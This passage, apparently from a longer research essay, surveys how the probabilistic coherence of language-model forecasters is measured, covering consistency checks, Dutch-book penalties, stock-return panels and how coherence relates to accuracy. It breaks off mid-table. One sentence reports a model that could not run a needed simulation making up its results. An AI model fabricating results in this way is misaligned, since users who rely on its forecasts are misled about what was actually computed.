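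In the table below, c(A) is the credence in A, and c(B given A) is the credence in B supposing A is true. If A turns out false, a question about B given A has no answer, and a trader neither gains nor loses on it.

The examples concern rain tomorrow in Boston (A), New York (B) and Philadelphia (C). A coherent forecaster gives a probability of 0.4 to rain in both Boston and New York, 0.2 to rain in Boston but not New York, 0.1 to rain in New York but not Boston, and 0.3 to rain in neither.

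| Relation | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | c(A) + c(not A) = 1 | Rain in Boston has 0.6, so no rain there has 0.4 |
| Paraphrase | c(A) = c(A reworded) | "It will rain in Boston" and "Boston will get rain" both have 0.6 |
| Consequence | c(A) ≤ c(D), if A implies D | Rain in Massachusetts has at least 0.6 |
| And | max(c(A) + c(B) − 1, 0) ≤ c(A and B) ≤ min(c(A), c(B)) | With 0.6 for Boston and 0.5 for New York, rain in both has between 0.1 and 0.5 |
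| Or | max(c(A), c(B)) ≤ c(A or B) ≤ min(1, c(A) + c(B)) | Rain in at least one has between 0.6 and 1 |
| And–or | c(A) + c(B) = c(A or B) + c(A and B) | 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.7 + 0.4 |
| But | c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B and not A) | 0.7 = 0.6 + 0.1 |
| Conditional | c(A) × c(B given A) = c(A and B) | 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4 |
| Chained conditional | c(A) × c(B given A) × c(C given A and B) = c(A and B and C) | If rain in Philadelphia has 0.5 given rain in the other two, rain in all three has 0.6 × 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
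| Expected evidence | c(A) = c(A given B) × c(B) + c(A given not B) × (1 − c(B)) | 0.6 = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 |

### How large a discrepancy counts

The benchmark measures violations in two ways. One is the logarithmic penalty, which is the largest profit a trader can guarantee. Profit means the same thing for all ten relations, so the team can add up profits from different checks.

The other measure, the frequentist metric, compares a discrepancy with the random error of an idealized forecaster. Imagine that she has a perfect simulator of the world. For each question, she runs it n times and reports how often the event happened. Her answers won't be perfectly coherent, because she runs new simulations for every question. If an event has probability p, the error in her credence has variance p(1 − p)/n. If her credences in a claim and its negation are a and b, the standard deviation of the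 error in their total is therefore about √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) divided by √n. The frequentist metric leaves out n and divides the discrepancy by the rest:

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both credences are 0 or 1. The team derives a similar formula for each of the other relations. For a relation that only sets limits, such as "consequence", the metric is zero if the credences are within those limits.

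The team sets n to 400 and allows a discrepancy of up to 2.58 standard deviations, which the idealized forecaster would exceed only about 1% of the time. This makes the threshold 2.58/√400 = 0.129. Credences of 0.5 and 0.59 in a claim and its negation score 0.128 and just pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail. The second pair's logarithmic penalty is also just above that measure's threshold of 0.01, so the two measures are almost equally strict here. The free will credences of 0.7 and 0.5 score 0.295 on the frequentist metric, more than twice the threshold.

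### Failure rates in 2024

The table shows how often two OpenAI models failed each check. One is o1-mini, an early model trained to reason before answering. The other is GPT-4o, instructed to reason first and tested on the questions about events up to 2028.

| Relation | o1-mini, platform questions, logarithmic | o1-mini, platform questions, frequentist | o1-mini, news questions, logarithmic | GPT-4o, 2028 questions, logarithmic |
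|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 61% | 52% | 49% |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 61% | 53% | 37% |
| Consequence | 27% | 29% | 18% | 7% |
| And | 24% | 27% | 23% | 23% |
| Or | 48% | 50% | 48% | 36% |
| And–or | 65% | 71% | 57% | 46% |
| But | 60% | 79% | 63% | 58% |
| Conditional | 41% | 52% | 66% | 66% |
| Chained conditional | 30% | 45% | 54% | 65% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 69% | 45% | 35% |

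On the platform questions, o1-mini failed negation almost twice as often as the chained conditional, although negation is the simpler relation. This doesn't show that it was better at chained conditionals, because it failed the two about equally often on the news questions. The logarithmic threshold also allows a large proportional error in small probabilities, and the probability that three events all happen is usually small. If three credences multiply to 0.10, the forecaster can give 0.16 to the conjunction and still pass. The frequentist metric would fail this forecast if the three credences were equal, and it gives a higher failure rate for chained conditionals in general.

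The "consequence" and "and" checks have low failure rates partly because they only set limits on the credences. In the rain example, "and" allows any credence from 0.1 to 0.5 in rain in both cities, while "and–or" allows only one value once the other three credences are fixed.

Reasoning before answering didn't reliably make a model more coherent. On the news questions, o1-mini had an average logarithmic penalty of 0.06, compared with 0.03 for GPT-4o-mini, which answered without reasoning first. GPT-4o-mini failed the negation check less often, at 43%, but failed the conditional check 88% of the time.

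### Questions about 2028 and results from newer models

The benchmark for long-range forecasts contains 900 questions and 3,000 checks, 300 for each relation. The questions include whether Australia's GDP will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years before 2028 and whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union by then. If the questions end up in a model's training data, the model can't memorize the correct answers, because none exist yet. A developer could still train a model specifically to pass the published checks, so *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* suggests keeping some questions secret in future versions.

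Few people have published results on this set since. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 forecasting questions drawn from the news. They rewarded accuracy and a version of the Brier score, but not coherence. They report large improvements on the long-range consistency checks, though an overall improvement need not mean an improvement on every relation.

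Other researchers have tested recent models with their own questions and measures, so their results can't be compared directly with o1-mini's failure rates. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two checks between possible outcomes of the same event, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for outcomes that imply each other. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never gave "A and B" a higher probability than A when tested in English. But they failed between 29% and 33% of the checks on "dose-response" questions, where a probability should move in a fixed direction as some quantity increases. Such a failure may be a mistake about the world rather than incoherence, unless the events are nested so that one implies the next.

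Models still have trouble with relations that require an exact total. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 with web search on questions from ForecastBench. Its squared error on negation was 0.047, or a typical discrepancy of about 0.22, slightly more than in the free will example. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability, the rule behind the expected evidence check, and found that coherence varied about 4.5-fold between them.

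The way a tester obtains the probabilities also matters. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared two methods on the same open model, Qwen3.8-27B. The violation of the negation rule was 0.293 when the tester used the probabilities the model assigned to the first token of its answer, and 0.122 when the model stated a probability in words. Jev, a model that produces probabilities directly with its decisions, had a violation of 0.064. A penalty therefore depends on both the model and the method of asking, and changing the method can matter more than changing the model.

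### Faults in the test

A consistency check is reliable only if its questions are related in the way it assumes, and writing an exact negation of a real forecasting question is hard. The benchmark's developers use as an illustration a Metaculus question whose title asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2030. Its detailed rules count a landing up to the end of December 2030 and require at least one person to go out onto the surface. Suppose the generated negation follows the title and asks whether SpaceX will fail to land anyone before 2030. If SpaceX first lands people in mid-2030 and they walk on Mars, the answer to both questions is yes. A coherent forecaster could therefore give the two questions probabilities that add up to more than 1, and the benchmark would penalize her for the question writer's mistake.

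The checking step should catch such errors, but GPT-4o did both the checking and most of the writing, so it may have missed mistakes it tends to make. Fluri and colleagues checked their generated questions by hand and still warn that some paraphrases might describe different events. Anyone who reports a failure rate should have people read a sample of the failures, since faulty groups are likely to be more common there than among the passes.

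Random variation can also produce failures. Suppose a model's answers to a question and to its negation each vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. On average the model is coherent, but if the errors are independent and roughly normal, a single pair of answers will exceed the frequentist threshold about one time in five. The threshold allows for less variation than this because the number of simulations, 400, was chosen by convention and not to match how much any particular model's answers vary.

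Noise explains only part of the incoherence. When Fluri and colleagues asked the same question four times, random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had found with paraphrases. Averaging ten runs of Yuan and colleagues' GPT-5.1 forecaster reduced its violations by about 42% on sets of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes and by about 53% on nested events. *Latent Coherence* found that persistent incoherence was specific to particular questions.

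A tester can separate noise from persistent contradictions by asking each question several times. Both matter to someone who acts on a single answer, but averaging removes only the noise, so the contradictions need a different remedy.

Joining unrelated questions causes a different problem. The relevance ratings removed the worst combinations, but one published example is a question about the space industry's revenue given that the Democrats win the House of Representatives. The laws of probability still apply to such pairs, so a failure shows incoherence, but a pass is less informative. A model that ignores the condition and gives the same credence in A whether or not B happens will satisfy the expected evidence relation, whatever its credence in B. This is also the right answer for unrelated events, so the check can't distinguish a model that accounts for how the events are related from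 one that doesn't.

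## Testing a whole set of related events at once

A forecaster can pass many small consistency checks and still be incoherent. Suppose someone divides a stock's possible returns tomorrow into four ranges and has a credence of 0.27 in each. For each range, she has a credence of 0.73 that the return will fall outside it, and for each pair of ranges, she has a credence of 0.5 that the return will fall in one of the two. She passes the check on negation because her credences in every event and its negation add up to 1. She also passes the check on consequence, because no range has a higher credence than a pair containing it, but her credences in the four ranges add up to 1.08 instead of 1.

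A bettor who sells her a bet on every range makes 0.02 per unit of total stake. If he could bet only on two ranges and on the two combined, he would make about 0.013, because the incoherence is spread over many answers and each small group of them shows only part of it.

An event panel is a set of events whose logical relations are known and whose credences are tested together. The linear program for the betting penalty takes the whole panel as input, so it also detects incoherence that involves many answers.

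### Fourteen questions about one day's return

Andrews and Sarkar built their panels from stock returns, as in the earlier example of a Dutch book. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 16 events. Leaving out the impossible event and the certain one gives a panel of 14: four single ranges, six pairs and four triples.

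The test covered 100 stock-days, with two stocks for each of 50 trading dates sampled between August and December 2025. The models received each stock's previous 60 returns but not the company's name. Each question went to a separate session, as if different users had asked, and the models answered to four decimal places.

Fifteen models gave 365,100 answers in total. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, gave 345,500 of them because Andrews and Sarkar used it for all their variations on the basic test. OpenAI released it before the first date in the sample, so its training data was unlikely to include the returns.

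The mean guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This profit equals the largest change needed on any single answer, so making Mistral's answers coherent meant changing at least one of the 14 by about 20 percentage points on average, twice the correction needed in the free will example. For GPT-OSS-120B the average was 0.2 percentage points. Rounding could produce a profit of at most 0.00005, which is too small to explain even this figure.

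GPT-OSS-120B was also less consistent on some stock-days than on average. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Andrews and Sarkar chose this model because early tests suggested that it was unusually coherent, so their further experiments may not show how the other models would respond. Among the 15 models, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

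### Events that link two stocks or several days

A larger panel covered two stocks, with the 14 events for each and the 16 combinations of a range for one with a range for the other. Without the combinations, the bettor can do no better than bet against the worse of the two stocks' sets of answers, because his total stake is limited. Adding the combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's average for a single stock. Adding events that combined several days also raised the average profit.

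Adding events could not have lowered the penalty, since it gave the bettor more to choose from. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared panels of equal size. Each panel had the four ranges for stock A and four combinations of a range for A with a range for B. In a "linked" panel, the combinations divided up one of A's ranges. For example, the four combinations might pair A falling below −1 with B falling in each of its four ranges, so their credences must add up to the credence that A falls below −1. In a "dispersed" panel, each combination used a different range of A, so its credence only had to be no higher than the credence in that range.

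The average profit was 0.001 higher for linked panels than for dispersed ones, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison across two days. The model answered each question in a separate session, so it had no information about which panel the question belonged to. The difference therefore shows that linked panels detect more of the incoherence in a model's answers, not that linked questions make the model less coherent.

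### Returns two, five and ten years ahead

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns that nobody will know for years. Each question was about a single day's return, on the first trading day after the 2-, 5- or 10-year anniversary of the original date, assuming the stock still traded. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. These are three to four times the next-day figure, but they don't grow as the date gets further away. The wording also changed, so how far ahead the date was may not explain the increase.

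The earliest of these questions won't resolve until August 2027, but their penalties were available immediately. These questions are easier to test than philosophical ones because everyone agrees that a return in 2035 will fall in exactly one of the four ranges, while people disagree about whether determinism and moral responsibility can both be real.

### Asking all the questions together

When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one query, its incoherence almost disappeared, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its negation together also reduced incoherence, but asking about pairs of events where neither implied the other increased it.

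In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar effect with questions from ForecastBench. They tested negation, paraphrase and chains of six nested events, with ten sets of questions for each. When they asked the questions in separate chats, more than half of the sets contained a violation for almost every combination of model and check. When they asked the same questions in one dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Every violation counts equally in these rates, so credences of 0.60 and 0.41 in a claim and its negation count as much as 0.60 and 0.90.

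Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the elementary rules of probability but lack a persistent representation shared across conversations. This fits the results, but a model with its earlier answers in context can also make its answers coherent by arithmetic alone. If it has just given a claim 0.6, it can give the negation 0.4 without assessing the negation itself. With all 14 stock questions in context, it only has to choose four probabilities that add up to 1 and sum them in the right combinations.

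Evaluators should ask questions about related events separately if they want to know whether different users will get compatible answers, and together if they only want a coherent set of forecasts.

### Remarks that shouldn't matter

In another variation, Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. One requester mentioned drinking coffee that morning, and another mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. Others said they were scared about the stock or had a tenth of their savings in it. At least six of the seven notes significantly increased incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The largest increases came from the notes in which the requester felt optimistic or had a gut feeling that the probability was about 70%.

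Giving some weight to the requester's gut feeling isn't obviously irrational, whereas the remark about coffee is the same irrelevant information in every session. But giving weight to the gut feeling can make forecasts incoherent, because the same note accompanied every question. One session contained the opinion that an event had a 70% chance, and another contained the same opinion about its negation. Suppose a forecaster would otherwise give 0.5 to each and moves a tenth of the way towards the requester's figure. She gives 0.52 both times, and a bettor can guarantee 0.02 per unit of stake, ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual average.

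Relevant information could also make the answers less coherent. Naming the company increased incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline about the company increased it a lot. Telling the model how many past returns had fallen in each range reduced incoherence, but instructing it to count them itself and then adjust the proportions increased incoherence.

Random variation explains little of this. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging the runs helped only modestly. A model can give very stable answers to one prompt and still change them when the prompt mentions coffee. For GPT-5.1, by contrast, Yuan and colleagues had removed about half of the violations by averaging.

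### The same claim in two formats

Dragonevskiy tested whether small models give the same claim the same credence when the form of the question changes. His single-author preprint has not been peer reviewed. He wrote down his criteria before each experiment but kept them in his own records rather than in an external registry, so outsiders can't confirm the dates.

The first experiment used 600 groups of related claims, some about invented things and others about real capitals, mountains, rivers and people's ages. Four models answered in three formats: Russian yes-or-no questions, English true-or-false questions and Russian questions with numbered options. Dragonevskiy took each model's credences from the probabilities it gave to the first token (a word or part of a word) of its answer.

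He had decided to abandon the project if the median profit within formats was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. Afterwards he compared the two formats that had worked properly:

| Model | Median profit within formats | Mean profit between formats | Claims with a profit above 0.25 between formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
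| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

A bettor can profit when the price of a bet on the claim differs between formats by buying the bet in the format where it is lower and selling the same bet in the other. The payouts cancel, so he keeps the difference in price. The profit is that difference spread over both stakes, so a profit of 0.15 means the two credences differ by 0.30.

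One column gives medians and the other gives means, so the contrast between them is less sharp than it looks. If most groups of claims are nearly coherent but a few are badly incoherent, the median won't show those few. The median also pools several relations. For negation alone, the 7-billion-parameter model had medians of 0.038 in the Russian format and 0.105 in the English one, so its incoherence within a format wasn't always negligible.

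The same model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals and ages. On comparisons of mountains and rivers, the median profits were 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair of bets. Dragonevskiy attributes this to the model's uncertainty about those facts.

Some of the gap could come from the way he read the answers. In an early run, one answer letter matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which reversed the results, so he discarded that run. The numbered format barely agreed with the other two, so he left it out of the comparison. The two remaining formats differ in both language and answer words, so it is impossible to tell which difference caused the gap.

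### How learning to predict text could produce the gap

Dragonevskiy also gives a theoretical reason to expect such gaps. Suppose everything written about free will comes from two authors who write equally often. One always says humans have free will, and writes 80% essays and 20% letters. The other always says they don't, and writes 20% essays and 80% letters.

A model that predicts these texts perfectly must use the form of a text as evidence about its author. It should expect a text to affirm free will with probability 0.8 if it starts as an essay and 0.2 if it starts as a letter. The model is coherent within each form, since its probabilities for a denial are 0.2 and 0.8. But if we treat its probabilities for an affirmation as credences that humans have free will, a bettor can sell the model a $1 bet on free will for 80 cents in an essay and buy it back for 20 cents in a letter. He makes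 60 cents whether or not humans have free will, or 0.3 per unit of total stake.

More text from the same authors wouldn't help, because the model already predicts perfectly. Its training rewards it for predicting what comes next in each text but doesn't compare its answers to the same claim in two texts. In general, if each author uses their favourite form with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two credences are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, which differ by ρ.

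Dragonevskiy accepts that the form of a question is evidence about who is writing, which might suggest that the model has made no mistake, but points out that a user chooses the form freely and that this choice is no evidence about free will. A user wants the probability that the claim is true, which is different from the probability that a text will affirm it.

The argument shows that perfect text prediction can produce a gap, but not that it produced the gaps in the table. The models Dragonevskiy tested had further training after learning to predict text, and nobody measured how style and opinion were correlated in their training data. He also warns that finding a pattern afterwards that matches the theorem doesn't test it.

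### Changing credences in response to evidence

A panel tests a model's credences at one time. Other recent work tests whether a model updates its credences correctly when it receives evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the new credence in a hypothesis should be proportional to the old credence times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

A model can be coherent before and after the evidence and still break this rule. In one of Filbry and colleagues' tests, Gemma 4 31B had to identify an invented protein from a measurement. The prompt gave the starting probability of each of four proteins and the distribution of its measurements. After one measurement, the correct credences were 0.967 for one protein, 0.033 for another, and almost 0 for the other two. Without reasoning first, the model gave 0.643 and 0.357. These add up to 1, so a panel of questions about the four proteins would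 not reveal the error. With reasoning, the model gave the correct numbers.

In a harder version with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed a simulation but couldn't run one, so it made up the results. When it could write and run code, its credences were close to correct.

Tests of this kind give mixed results on how much model size helps. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* reports that, among models trained only to predict text, larger and more capable ones update more consistently with the theorem. Samanta (2026), in *BayesBench*, found that larger models were better at accumulating evidence over several turns, but that this didn't reliably improve their predictions. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same question many times in a row, and their probabilities for the possible answers drifted at first, even though they received no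 new evidence.

Following Bayes' rule more closely doesn't always improve results either. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways for models to use evidence and measured how far each departed from the rule. Methods that departed from it often did better on practical tasks than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities are inaccurate. Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if the probabilities that go into it are right, and a heuristic learned in training may partly correct for bad ones.

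### Do the numbers express a belief?

Researchers who measure incoherence usually don't claim that a model believes the probabilities it states. Andrews and Sarkar describe coherence as a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. *BASIL* (2025), a study of whether models change their probabilities to agree with users, uses "belief" to mean a stated estimate, without assuming that the estimate matches anything inside the model.

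One reason for caution is that a model's measured credences depend on how the tester obtains them. *Beyond Calibration* tested Qwen3.8-27B's credences in a statement and its negation, which should add up to 1. They added up to 0.74 on average when measured by first-token probabilities, and to 1.05 when the model stated its probabilities in words. With first-token probabilities, the model gave both the statement and its negation a probability below 0.5 in 196 of 480 pairs. If the model has one underlying credence in each statement, at least one of these methods distorts it.

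The probabilities that models give are not arbitrary, even when they are incoherent. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* found that models' errors resemble people's, and that their repeated answers about the same event vary most for middling probabilities, as people's do. People have beliefs despite such errors, so incoherent answers don't show that a model has none. A model might have a stable credence that it reports badly, or it might form a new one for each prompt.

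These possibilities affect which answers should have to agree. Andrews requires agreement only within a single role. Dragonevskiy asks the deployer to declare which format changes preserve the question's meaning, and requires agreement across those. Both approaches let an evaluator penalize a model without deciding what the model believes. A user who asks about free will in Russian and then in English has reason to expect the same answer, however the model produces it.

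One can also compare the probabilities a model states with the choices it makes. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* gives models diagnosis problems and sets out conditions under which their choices would count against the probabilities they report. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) treats agreement between statements and choices as a separate question from coherence. Someone who gives 0.7 to a thesis and 0.5 to its negation might bet at those prices, so she could be sincere and still lose money. A model could also state coherent probabilities and ignore them when it acts.

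## Whether more coherent forecasters are more accurate

A low incoherence penalty would be more useful on questions that never resolve if it were also a sign of accuracy. Researchers have looked for a link between coherence and accuracy on questions with known answers, and their results bear on three claims: that coherent forecasters tend to be accurate, that making a forecaster more coherent makes it more accurate, and that training a forecaster for accuracy makes it more coherent. Evidence for one claim isn't evidence for the others.

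### Comparing forecasters

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* compared each forecaster's average violation on each check with its Brier score on the base questions. A positive correlation means the more incoherent forecasters had worse Brier scores.

| Relation | Logarithmic, platform questions | Logarithmic, news questions | Frequentist, platform questions | Frequentist, news questions |
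|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| And–or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
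| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The two conditional checks correlate strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions, but on the news questions, the forecasters that did worse on negation were slightly more accurate. I wouldn't read much into any single number. The 40 correlations for individual checks all come from the same small group of forecasters, so the highest and lowest are probably due in part to chance. The correlation for the expected evidence check on the platform questions is 0.20 or 0.77, depending on how one measures the same violations.

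The bottom row is more reliable but still uncertain. With a dozen independent forecasters, for example, a correlation of 0.49 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.12 to 0.83. These forecasters weren't independent, since some were the same model with and without an instruction to reason first.

The team excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 0.5, because including them would have unfairly strengthened the case for a correlation. The exclusion makes the result more convincing but limits it to forecasters known to do better than guessing. An evaluator without the answers couldn't compute the Brier scores needed to make the same selection.

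Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger relationship on their stock questions. Their rankings of 15 models by guaranteed profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Coherence also separated the models more clearly than accuracy did. Average profits differed by a factor of about 100, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 had clearly different profits, but only 32 had clearly different Brier scores.

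Part of this correlation is built in, because both measures use the same answers. By the dominance theorem, an incoherent set of answers has a worse Brier score than some coherent alternative, however the events turn out. Mistral Small 3.2's average profit of 0.199 implies an average Brier penalty of at least 0.04 per panel, or about 0.003 per event. That minimum is roughly a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models' Brier scores, so the true share could be larger.

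Leaked answers could also produce a correlation between coherence and accuracy. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that information from after the forecast date can get into a test in many ways, which makes accuracy on past events hard to trust. Several of the models Andrews and Sarkar tested were trained on data from after the sample period. A model that remembered every return would be both perfectly accurate and perfectly coherent. Withholding the companies' names made recall less likely but didn't rule it out.

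### Ability as a common cause

More capable models may be both more coherent and more accurate, without either causing the other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* reports that the forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, had a correlation of 0.55 with their Brier scores on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The combined checks correlated somewhat more strongly with Brier scores, so they may measure something about forecasting that a general exam misses.

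Measuring how much they add would require holding ability fixed. If violations and exam errors had a correlation of 0.6, the correlation of 0.62 between the logarithmic penalty and Brier scores on the platform questions would drop to about 0.43 among forecasters with the same exam results.

Research on people points to a similar common cause. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* tested poker players and found that experts were more coherent and more accurate than amateurs and novices. Within each group, the more coherent players also tended to be more accurate. The study measured coherence and accuracy on different judgments, so the built-in link can't explain the result. Some earlier studies found no relationship, which the paper attributes to low statistical power.

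They explain this by saying that people estimate a probability by imagining several cases and counting how often the event happens, and that some people imagine more cases than others. This resembles the idealized forecaster behind the frequentist metric, who runs a simulator of the world n times. Increasing n reduces random error, which makes her credences more coherent, but it also makes them more accurate only if the simulator is good. If the simulator is wrong about the world, more runs will bring her credences closer to a coherent set of wrong answers.

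One can hold ability fixed by comparing different answers from the same model. *Latent Coherence* did this with questions that had exact answers. In one, a model read reports from several sources about whether a textile plant would close, along with the sources' track records. It had to give the probability of closure, the probability that a certain source was careful, and the probability of closure if that source was careful or careless. The correct answers fit together:

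0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

The test measured the gap between the direct answer and the answer implied by the other three. In all seven models, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap was large (more than about 12 percentage points for probabilities near 50%), the average error was two to five times as large as when the gap was small.

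Some of this link between gap and error is also automatic, because if two estimates of the same probability are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Harder questions could increase both the gap and the error. A user can still treat a large gap as a warning about an answer. Comparing models by their average gaps is riskier, since Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but Gemini's average error was almost twice as large.

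### Giving coherent people more weight

If coherent forecasters tend to be accurate, giving them more weight might improve a group's forecast. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked people extra questions related to the main one. They used the answers to adjust each person's forecasts, then gave the more coherent people more weight in the average. In two studies, this improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

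The extra questions also help with people who say 50% to mean they have no idea. Someone who does this for each of three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, has credences that add up to 1.5. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites other work in which adjusting and weighting both helped, and tests them on probabilities derived from people's relative judgments.

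Weighting people by coherence assumes only that more coherent people tend to be more accurate. Adjusting their answers to be coherent is a separate step, which helps only if the adjustment makes the answers more accurate. The 30% figure covers both steps together, so it doesn't show how much the adjustment contributed.

### Repairing a forecaster's answers

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* tested repairs with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, the program writes related questions, such as the negation, and puts all of them to an ordinary language model. It then finds the coherent prices that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against the model's answers, and returns only the new price for the original question.

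This doesn't automatically make the program coherent. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program answers the original question with about 0.55, halfway between the first two numbers. It answers the first paraphrase with about 0.65, so its answers still differ by about 0.1.

One remedy is to apply the program repeatedly, with each layer repairing the answers from the layer before. The team tried up to four layers with GPT-4o-mini. If questions come in pairs, each layer doubles the number of answers needed from the underlying model, so a single forecast with four layers can require 16.

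The repairs reduced violations on the checks they were designed for, most for negation, less for paraphrase and least for expected evidence. Additional layers reduced violations further, and a version that repaired both negation and paraphrase improved on both. But the program did not reliably improve on other checks or forecast more accurately. The team tried only a few versions because of the cost, so these results are preliminary.

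Dragonevskiy tried a simpler repair on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without training the model further, he replaced its answers to each of 206 pairs of related claims about real things with the nearest coherent pair of answers. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points on claims and their negations, from 52.7% to 61.2%, but fell by 3.3 points on pairs of paraphrases, from 50.0% to 46.8% after rounding. The drop amounts to at most about 14 claims, so it may be due to chance.

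### Why the dominance theorem doesn't promise more

These results may seem to contradict the theorem that moving to the nearest coherent credences improves the Brier score in every world. But the theorem concerns the total score for the whole set of claims. Here are the scores for each claim in the free will example when the credences move from 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4:

| Credence | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
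|---|---|---|
| A, before: 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| A, after: 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Not-A, before: 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Not-A, after: 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

The total falls by 0.02 in both cases, but one of the two answers always gets worse. ArbitrageForecaster keeps only the answer to the question it was asked. If that question is A and A is true, the repair makes the answer worse by 0.07. ArbitrageForecaster could still have improved on average, since combining two estimates often cancels some of their errors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

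Dragonevskiy kept both answers in each pair, so his repair must have improved their total Brier score. He proves that this holds even for a repair that enforces only some of the logical relations, such as those between pairs. But he reports accuracy as the percentage of correct answers, which can fall while the Brier score improves. Suppose a model gives 0.55 and 0.35 to two wordings of a true claim, and an answer counts as correct if it is above 0.5. The repair changes both to 0.45. The total Brier score improves from 0.625 to 0.605, but the number of correct answers falls from one to zero.

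The guaranteed improvement can also be tiny. For GPT-OSS-120B, the average guaranteed profit on a panel of 14 stock events was about 0.002. At that profit, some coherent set of answers differs from the model's by at most 0.002 on each event, so the squared distance to the nearest coherent set is at most 14 × 0.002², or about 0.00006. A typical total Brier score for 14 such events is about 2.8, so making the answers coherent guarantees an improvement of no more than 0.002%. Nearly all of the model's inaccuracy comes from not knowing what the stock will do, and coherence can't correct that.

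A larger improvement depends on knowing which answers to change. On the questions where *Latent Coherence* found large gaps, the implied answer was closer to the truth than the direct one 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. Across all questions, the implied answer was closer less than half the time for every model. Always replacing the direct answer with the implied one would therefore make most models' forecasts no better or slightly worse.

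### Training for accuracy

A forecaster who gives 1 to every truth and 0 to every falsehood is coherent, because her credences match a possible world. But getting closer to the truth doesn't always make her more coherent. If A is true and she moves from 0.5 in both A and its negation to 0.8 in A and 0.4 in its negation, her total Brier score improves from 0.50 to 0.20, but her credences become incoherent because they now add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

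Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the outcomes of past events, which made its forecasts more accurate. They then ran the consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028. These are the average violations before and after training:

| Relation | Logarithmic, before | Logarithmic, after | Frequentist, before | Frequentist, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
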